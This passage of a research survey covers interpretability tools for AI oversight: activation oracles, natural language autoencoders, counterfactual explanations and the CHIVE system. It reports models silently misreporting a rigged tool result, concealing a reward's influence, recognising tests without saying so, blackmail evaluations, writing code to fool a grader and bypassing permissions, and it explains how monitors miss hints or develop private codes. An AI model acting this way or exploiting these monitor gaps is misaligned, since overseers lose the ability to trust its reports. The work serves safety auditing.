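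The shutdown case depended on a readable chain of thought, but Lindsey shares AISI's concern about the decline of such evidence. Overseers therefore need tools for reading activations more urgently, though these don't have to be circuit diagrams. Anthropic has increasingly turned to methods that describe a model's internal activity in plain language.

### The case for continuing

Some critics think the demand for quick results will prevent important discoveries. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one researcher argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories and would have achieved less if they had tried. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers compare interpretability with methods that take less effort and look only at outputs, they keep whatever wins, even if it adds nothing to their understanding of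 the model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to doubts about whether interpretability is useful with examples, such as an analysis of how language models copy repeated patterns, which led to better model designs.

These arguments support the goal but don't show that it is achievable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) offers evidence that it may be closer than most researchers think. Researchers adopted SAEs largely because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread such examples and that most neurons are understandable without a second network to untangle them.

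In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The shares depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activity is given, so Cammarata presents the conclusion as a working hypothesis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some independent support. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

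If this is right, a circuit diagram could use the model's own neurons as its nodes, with no substitute for the blocks of neurons and no error nodes to make up for the substitute's mistakes. The diagram might still be too large to read. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, describes an experiment that kept only the most active neurons in a model with 35 billion parameters. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the experiment could keep 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that the model had selected for a token, while prediction error rose by just 2.9%. That still means hundreds of nodes per layer for every token, before any pruning.

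inneratom-ai then applied the same limit on prediction error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons: in the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the larger models have so many more neurons, the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a clear label, an auditor would have more of them to read in the larger models, which are usually the ones whose behaviour matters most.

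## Text descriptions of a model's internal activations

An activation description is a few sentences that anyone can read, whereas most overseers could not read a diagram with hundreds of nodes for every token. But nobody can see how the model that wrote the description arrived at it. Activation oracles write descriptions in answer to questions, while natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write them without being asked a question.

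### Activation oracles

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model under study and then receives extra training. A researcher might give it the prompt "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the three separate question marks holds the place of one activation. Early in the oracle's computation, the software adds the activation to whatever the oracle has computed at that position:

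h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation, v is the activation from the model under study, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers have comparable strength.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples were questions about instructions a model had received, such as to act like a pirate. Others were yes/no questions about a text. In the largest group, the oracle had to give the words just before or after the activation's position. The trained oracles could also answer some questions very unlike these. When a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

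An oracle trained on neighbouring words may answer correctly just by recovering the nearby text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a test that rules this out. The researchers gave a model either a complete maths problem or one that lacked a necessary quantity, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in its reasoning in either case. The words were identical but the model's internal state should have differed, so an oracle that used the state should have answered differently. The tested oracle gave the same answer to both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing quantity, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

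In another test, an AI judge classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers as vague or generic, which makes them hard to prove wrong. More specific answers were often invented. When the researchers asked what result the model was about to give for arithmetic problems, the oracle offered "10" and "12" for every problem, including one whose answer was −8,369. The oracle did better when the researchers pushed the model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, with its answers reflecting the change before the model's text did.

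*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training examples modestly but significantly reduced vagueness and invention. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to sample several answers and keep an answer only if enough of the samples agree. With either remedy, the question still influences the answer. If an auditor asks whether an applicant's sex affected a decision, the question suggests a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%.

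### How a natural language autoencoder works

NLAs avoid this problem because nobody asks them anything, and their training needs no examples with known answers. An NLA has two parts, both adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation, in the place where a prompt would normally contain a word, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction loss:

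loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ average of ‖h − m‖²

In this formula, m is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced m would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing m gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.70.

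Training cannot start with plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer would never have received an activation in place of a word and would write nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to write Claude's summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the FVE was usually 0.3 to 0.4.

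Reinforcement learning then trained the verbalizer to write new descriptions with a low reconstruction error, while the reconstructor was trained on the same descriptions. A penalty kept the verbalizer's wording close to the style it had learned in the warm start. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't depend on whether a description is true or readable. A false or garbled description scores as well as a true, readable one if the reconstructor can use it equally well. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The warm start and the penalty make the descriptions readable and give them their style. The independent commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that their inner-monologue tone partly reflects Opus 4.5's portrayal of how a thinking model would sound.

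*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* distinguishes words that identify an activation from words that explain what it does. In the invented description of the rejected CV, "female applicant, student clubs" might be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. "Assessment turning negative" could then be false without penalty, as long as it did not make the reconstruction less like the original activation.

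### The tool that returned 492

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers noticed that it sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one case, a user asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. An auditor could not tell from the output alone whether the model had overlooked the tool's result or knowingly replaced it.

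The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool and later went back to that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output did.

The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph can't distinguish between these interpretations, because the competition between 91 and 92 could look the same in either case. It supports the NLA's account of the arithmetic, but the evidence about intent, which matters more to an auditor, still comes from the descriptions.

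Researchers can also test a description by editing it. In another experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

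This is good evidence that the activation carried information about the reward and that this information affected the choice. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts the causal link but argues that it does not show that the model held a belief, since the model might respond to the edit as it would to a prompt that penalised even numbers. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

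### Confabulation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how often descriptions are wrong by having another model split them into claims and compare each claim with the text the target model had read. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about other details.

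Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true than isolated ones. But an auditor should not count each repetition as independent evidence. Neighbouring activations share much of their content, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it may repeat a mistake.

Another possible check is to delete a claim from the description and see whether the reconstructor's output gets worse, as it should if the claim is true. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results for single descriptions were too noisy to determine whether a particular claim was true.

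Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a stricter version of this test on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, replacing claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. The reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. A related check recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction held up under paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to rely more on the general subject than on specific facts.

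*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that an NLA can reconstruct activations well from false descriptions. The researchers first trained one NLA on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false, then applied reinforcement learning. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. The false summaries had usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that the part of the description about the last token contributes most to the reconstruction, so an NLA can apparently score well by describing the end of the text correctly, even if it makes up the rest.

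The ordinary NLA was not much better. The share of its claims that were plausible fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly constant during training, but Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open models and found that the rate rose (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026). In the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims lacked support in the text or contradicted it.

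Those same descriptions were informative enough that an AI judge, given only a description, could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. But one text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while its description contained the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". A reader of that description would correctly learn that the text was about someone's real name but would get the name wrong.

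All these checks concern the input text, which an overseer could read directly. Claims about the model's own processing are more important and harder to check. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests one such claim, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The activations contained this information, because a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could detect the hint's influence. But the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. So descriptions that contain nothing suspicious are not enough for an auditor to clear a model.

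The same study asked AI judges to pick the true account of a conversation from among versions with one or two altered claims. On a scale where 0% is the result with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, judges who read the transcript scored 92% to 100%. Those who read the NLA's description scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another, even though they could easily tell which conversation the description came from.

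Better training may make the descriptions more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a reward for verifiably true claims during the last 50 rounds of training, which substantially improved accuracy. Applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task so that a description gets a higher reward if it narrows the range of activations that could fit it. Confabulation then increased less during training, although this reward still does not depend on whether a claim is true.

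### Hidden codes and worsening prose

The verbalizer and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that human readers would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. These changes would disrupt a code that relied on exact words or their order. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. It fell much more when they shortened the descriptions to two or three sentences, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

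This is reassuring about the Claude NLAs but not about the method in general. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial texts with known content, and private codes appeared in all five standard runs. The reconstructor relied on false wording in the descriptions, but a separately trained reconstructor reading the same descriptions mostly did not. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* found signs of private conventions in one of the two released NLAs it examined.

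The paper also proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. If the verbalizer always swapped "accept" and "reject", and the reconstructor had learned to swap them back, the score would be the same, but the text would mislead every human reader.

The descriptions became steadily less well written as Anthropic trained its NLAs, since nothing in the loss rewards clear prose. Lek and colleagues counted about two defects per description in the released NLAs, such as unfinished sentences, repetition and contradictory statements.

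### Measuring unspoken awareness of a test

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, but they may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has used NLAs to look for this unspoken evaluation awareness.

For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's response and generated a description at each. Another model then judged whether each description referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

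They applied this to Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. NLA-measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fifty transcripts are too few to estimate the noise level precisely, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness. Anthropic reported a much clearer difference between a well-known coding benchmark, where it measured awareness on 26% of problems, and ordinary users' conversations with its chatbot, where it measured awareness on less than 1% of transcripts.

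In the blackmail evaluation, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript where the model did not blackmail Kyle or mention a test, a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across the evaluation, though, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens could easily miss the few sentences about a test. Even at tokens next to those sentences, the descriptions often showed no sign of awareness.

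The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers sample from each transcript. If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm and the alarms were independent, sampling 50 tokens would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts, and sampling 500 would flag about 39%. A result of 20% therefore does not mean the model was 20% sure it was being tested, or that it recognised a fifth of the tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

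The measure mostly changed as expected. It rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they pushed in the opposite direction. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were within the noise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that the same pattern would appear if the activations represented only that the prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark. A model could represent a question as exam-like without treating the conversation as a test of its own conduct. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that the NLA picks up something that differs between tests and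 ordinary use.

A stronger check needs cases in which researchers know whether the model recognised the test. To create them, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add the symbol § to its response whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Linear probes, activation oracles and a method that translates activations into likely words all failed to predict the symbol reliably from earlier activations. The researchers did not test NLAs, so the result does not contradict Anthropic's, but it shows that this kind of awareness is difficult to detect even when the cues are obvious.

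### Leads and testimony

The main advantage of an NLA is that its descriptions can suggest possibilities nobody had thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a distressed message written in English. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply, and even before the message mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. An auditor using an activation oracle would have had to suspect Russian before asking about it.

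Descriptions can also contain information that a model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model did this better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. In Anthropic's tests, AI agents found a planted motive more often with an NLA than without.

Reading activations this way takes a lot of compute, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This made it easier to detect passages in which a model was inventing records, since the signs were spread over many tokens, but harder to recover a secret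 word that showed up mainly at one position. An auditor who does not know what to look for therefore cannot know whether to average.

Because text descriptions are easy to read, people can also trust them too much. Anthropic's announcement of NLAs said the method "does speak for itself—literally", but also warned that descriptions can be wrong and recommended checking them in other ways. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* predicts that a regulator who had heard that NLAs reveal a model's thoughts would treat a description as testimony, and the lack of an incriminating one as proof of innocence. It adds that checking is easiest where it matters least. Researchers can use an attribution graph to check a description of a model's arithmetic, but they often have no independent test for a hidden goal in a model already in use.

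*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* also warns that if future training rewards models for activations with harmless descriptions, those descriptions could become useless as evidence. Grading a chain of thought can make it useless in a similar way.

Overseers can reasonably use a description to decide what to investigate next. If an NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned a female applicant and a negative assessment just before the hiring model's rejection, an auditor would have good reason to run the replacement test on many CVs. But the employer would not yet have grounds to tell the applicant that her sex was the reason.

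## Counterfactual examples

A counterfactual example is an altered input that changes the model's output. It is easier to check than an activation description because anyone who can run the model can try the altered input.

### Searching for the nearest input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the format mainly for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. To find such an input, software leaves the model unchanged and searches for the x′ that minimises

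λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output on the altered input, y′ is the desired output and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalises altered inputs that miss the desired output, and the second penalises those far from the original. The software repeats the search with increasing values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

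d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far feature k typically lies from its median. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and 10 years for age, then adding £15,000 to an income counts as a change of 1.5, and adding five years to an age counts as one of 0.5. Because the formula doesn't square the differences, it tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

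The choice of distance measure can determine whether a counterfactual is possible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would produce an average prediction. With plain squared differences, the search gave one student an earlier grade average of 8.4, although the usual American scale ends at 4. Exam scores cover a much wider range than grade averages, so an impossible change in grades counted as a small one. When the researchers scaled each feature by its spread, the search gave the same student a grade average of 2.9 and a much higher exam score.

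Software can't change a word by a small amount, so to make counterfactual examples from text, it usually deletes or replaces words and reruns the model after each change.

### Several valid answers

Most decisions have many counterfactuals. In the earlier Shapley example, the CV containing both "women's" and "chess" had a rejection score of 0.75. Suppose the model rejects any CV that scores above 0.70. Deleting "women's" lowers the score to 0.45 and deleting "chess" lowers it to 0.60, so either deletion changes the decision. An employer who showed the applicant only the "chess" deletion would make the model look odd and hide evidence of gender bias.

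Wachter and colleagues warn that although a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. In their law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, but those for white students never changed their race. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, and consider large-scale statistical analysis a better way to find systematic bias.

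The nearest counterfactual may also be unrealistic. Changes too small for a person to see can make an image classifier change its label, and the search for such changes is essentially the same as the search for counterfactuals. The resulting image meets the definition of a counterfactual, but a reader learns almost nothing from it about why the classifier chose the original label. Developers can limit the search to inputs that resemble real cases, but the edits then tend to be larger.

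Even a realistic counterfactual does not reveal a general rule. If deleting "women's" from "women's chess" reverses the decision on one borderline CV, the auditor still doesn't know whether the same deletion would matter for an applicant with ten years of experience, or whether deleting "women's" from "women's football" would have the same effect.

### A study of recidivism predictions

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) tested whether counterfactuals help people use a model's advice. The 559 participants each read 30 profiles of real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the profiles, and another also saw a model's risk score from 0 to 10.

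Four more groups saw the score with an explanation. Two of them saw three altered versions of the defendant's profile that would have moved the defendant across the model's threshold for high risk. For the "diverse" group, the software could alter any of the model's six features. For the "selective" group, it could alter only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge. Of the other two groups, one saw a full SHAP list of the features that had raised or lowered the score, and the other saw only the strongest feature in each direction.

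Ibrahim and colleagues calculated how much of the gap in accuracy between unaided people and the model each group closed:

gain = (group's accuracy − unaided people's accuracy) ÷ (model's accuracy − unaided people's accuracy)

| Shown with the profile | Gain |
|---|---|
| Risk score only | 0.56 |
| Score and full feature list | 0.54 |
| Score and strongest features | 0.47 |
| Score and diverse counterfactuals | 0.45 |
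| Score and selective counterfactuals | 0.38 |

No explanation made people significantly more accurate overall than the score alone. When the model was wrong, however, people with diverse counterfactuals did significantly better than people with only the score, and no other group did. They were also the only group whose opinion of the model's accuracy matched the accuracy they had experienced. The counterfactuals may have just made people more reluctant to follow the model, which would help when it was wrong and hurt when it was right. The study also compared the groups on many measures, so one or two significant results could be due to chance.

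Some participants disliked the counterfactuals because they explained "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Others ignored them because the altered defendants had far more convictions or were much older or younger. The software had generated the examples at random and for variety, so many probably differed from the original defendant more than they had to. One participant used them sensibly, lowering the estimate when a defendant's age was close to the point at which the model's score would have dropped, but this strategy depends on having examples near that threshold.

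### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

A user can also ask a language model to write a counterfactual for its own answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model labelled film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one statement followed from another. It then edited the text as little as possible to change its answer, and labelled the edited version.

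flip rate = edited texts that received a different label ÷ all edited texts

On film reviews, with a simple request, the flip rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest Llama model to 82.4% for the largest. Across all the tests, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

The flip rate can overstate how well a model can predict its own answers. If a model replaces "dull" with "engaging" in a film review, almost any competent classifier would change its answer, so the flip may show only that the model can tell positive reviews from negative ones.

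Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to list the words responsible for its answer and then change only those. This usually produced smaller edits that agreed better with the evidence people had marked. But the flip rate was higher than with the simple request in only 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It was lower in the other nine, including both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. Evidently, edits that look more reasonable to a person are not always a better guide to how the model behaves.

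A model can also achieve a high flip rate by changing the input far more than it needs to. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured this on simple tasks, such as using a house's size and number of rooms to predict whether it cost more than $1.5 million. They collected each model's predictions for every possible combination of values, so they knew the smallest change that would flip the prediction.

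When Mayne and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 for a counterfactual, its edits always changed its prediction, but they were larger than necessary by an average of 16% to 50% of the largest possible distance, depending on the task. To turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, o3 chose the maximum value for every feature in 46% of cases. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, the edits were much smaller, but only about 40% changed the prediction. Developers have since replaced the models they tested, but the researchers found no clear sign that more capable models did better.

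An overseer can catch a failed edit by running the model on the edited input, and can reduce an excessive edit by undoing its parts one at a time. Both checks require access to the model. A patient who reads that lower blood pressure would change a risk prediction may not have that access.

### CHIVE and the misread function

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so one changed response may be a coincidence. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures how often a behaviour occurs before and after an edit. The paper's system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), uses AI agents to find strange behaviour and investigate its causes.

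CHIVE runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each behaviour, it writes a yes/no question that another model can answer by reading a single response. The question stays the same throughout the investigation, so the behaviour's rates can be compared across prompts. An agent then tests about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting 30 new responses each time, and writes an explanation of the behaviour. A judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

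In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds the result down and adds "min". With "max" set to 10 and "min" to 2, the rounded number runs from 0 to 9, so the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma misstated the range, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 responses.

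The agent narrowed down the cause with its other edits. To turn such results into test questions, Karvonen and colleagues write claims that an edit changes the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims where the change fell in between. The last column applies these thresholds to the edits.

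| Prompt | Responses with the error | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| Renamed "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% | True |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% | True |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% | Left out |
| Request to find bugs added | 43% | Left out |
| Comment added to explain the parameters | 73% | False |
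| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% | False |

Parameter names that suggest limits evidently mislead Gemma, even when a comment explains what the parameters do. A list of edits like this comes much closer to a general rule than a single edit that flips the output.

The wide gap between the thresholds is necessary because 30 responses give only a rough estimate. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two batches of responses to the same prompt can easily differ by 13 points. A change of 50 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but an edit that counts as having no effect may still have a small effect.

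The agent's written explanation is less reliable than its measurements. The agent rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding mentioning a bug in order to seem helpful, even though asking for bugs had halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured changes as correct answers in their tests.

CHIVE can also expose a misleading chain of thought. Qwen3-8B had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning described the programme as a big hit. When the agent moved the title from the beginning of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30.

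A full investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating models: $0.20 for finding the behaviour, $0.96 for the experiments and $0.75 for the judge. This excludes the cost of running the model under study. The judge scores each investigation five times, which Karvonen and colleagues think is probably unnecessary. A simpler version for producing training data uses 10 responses per prompt and costs about $0.90. At $1.90 each, investigating all 5,085 alarms in the earlier monitoring example would cost just under $10,000, though many might involve behaviour too rare for 30 responses to measure.

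### Could other tools predict the effect of an edit?

Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's measurements to test activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by counterfactual simulation, with an AI agent as the reader. The agent read a transcript and a claim about an edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, it could also use one of these tools up to five times.

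They scored the estimates by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. These are the results for three different agents on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

| Agent's evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
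| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and the NLA and SAE clearly lowered Gemini's. The researchers also tried another target model, more tool calls, more activations per call and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better instructions, but the tools still didn't improve scores.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the agent could already see both in the transcript. It needed to know whether the feature caused the behaviour. Among 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the NLA descriptions that the agent requested explicitly named the feature as the cause for only three (0.6%). Descriptions of every token did so for only 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the agent could predict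 from the transcript.

The descriptions also made the agent more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes largely cancelled out.

In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't said which channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Without the NLA, the agent noticed the default and leaned towards the right answer, which was that changing it would change Gemma's choice. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so with the NLA the agent concluded that Gemma had picked a well-known name and that the default did not matter.

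Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs help auditors think of new explanations. They asked two Claude models older than the original NLA research to explain four puzzling behaviours from it, including the Russian reply to an English message. The models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts on each behaviour. The researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions of the behaviours, which may have made guessing easier. Even so, an auditor should probably ask a language model for explanations before paying for thousands of activation descriptions.

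### How far the negative result extends

The agents could read activations but not change them or the prompt, because otherwise they might have run the experiment or something close to it. The result therefore does not cover experiments like the one that replaced Texas features with California features. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the edit, so it is unclear how well any tool could have done.

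Anyone who can run the model could make the edit and see the result, so the test is mainly useful as a proxy for questions that no edit can answer. In their summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours CHIVE found are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes, whereas Anthropic uses these tools on more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader. Similar tools have helped in tests with planted behaviours, where training often leaves traces that don't appear in the prompt.

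One of the researchers comments in *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* that activation tools might still be most useful when, for example, a model refrains from seriously harming someone only because it has recognised a test. A more realistic scenario could check for this, but it is very hard to build a convincing test in which a model could kill someone. Another example is a model that knowingly gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice.

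These limits on the result are reasonable, but they don't provide evidence that the tools work in the harder cases. Anthropic's reports on new models have included statements like "the model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate". This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating such claims as suggestive when they rest on tool outputs alone.

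### Training a model to predict the effect of edits

Some overseers cannot rerun a model, and would benefit if it could reliably predict which changes would have affected its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, using tens of thousands of CHIVE results. On new cases, both models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it read the same transcripts.

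This ability apparently did not come from introspection. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a different result. Qwen3.6-27B was trained, partly on CHIVE-style edits, to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. On tests of behaviour such as flattery and lying, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907, while two larger outside models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. The paper attributes the gap partly to the observer's access to the model's internal state. However, an outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the two larger models may have been poor comparisons. Most of the test questions were also about what the model had already done,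 not what an edit would change.

### Triggers that nobody varies

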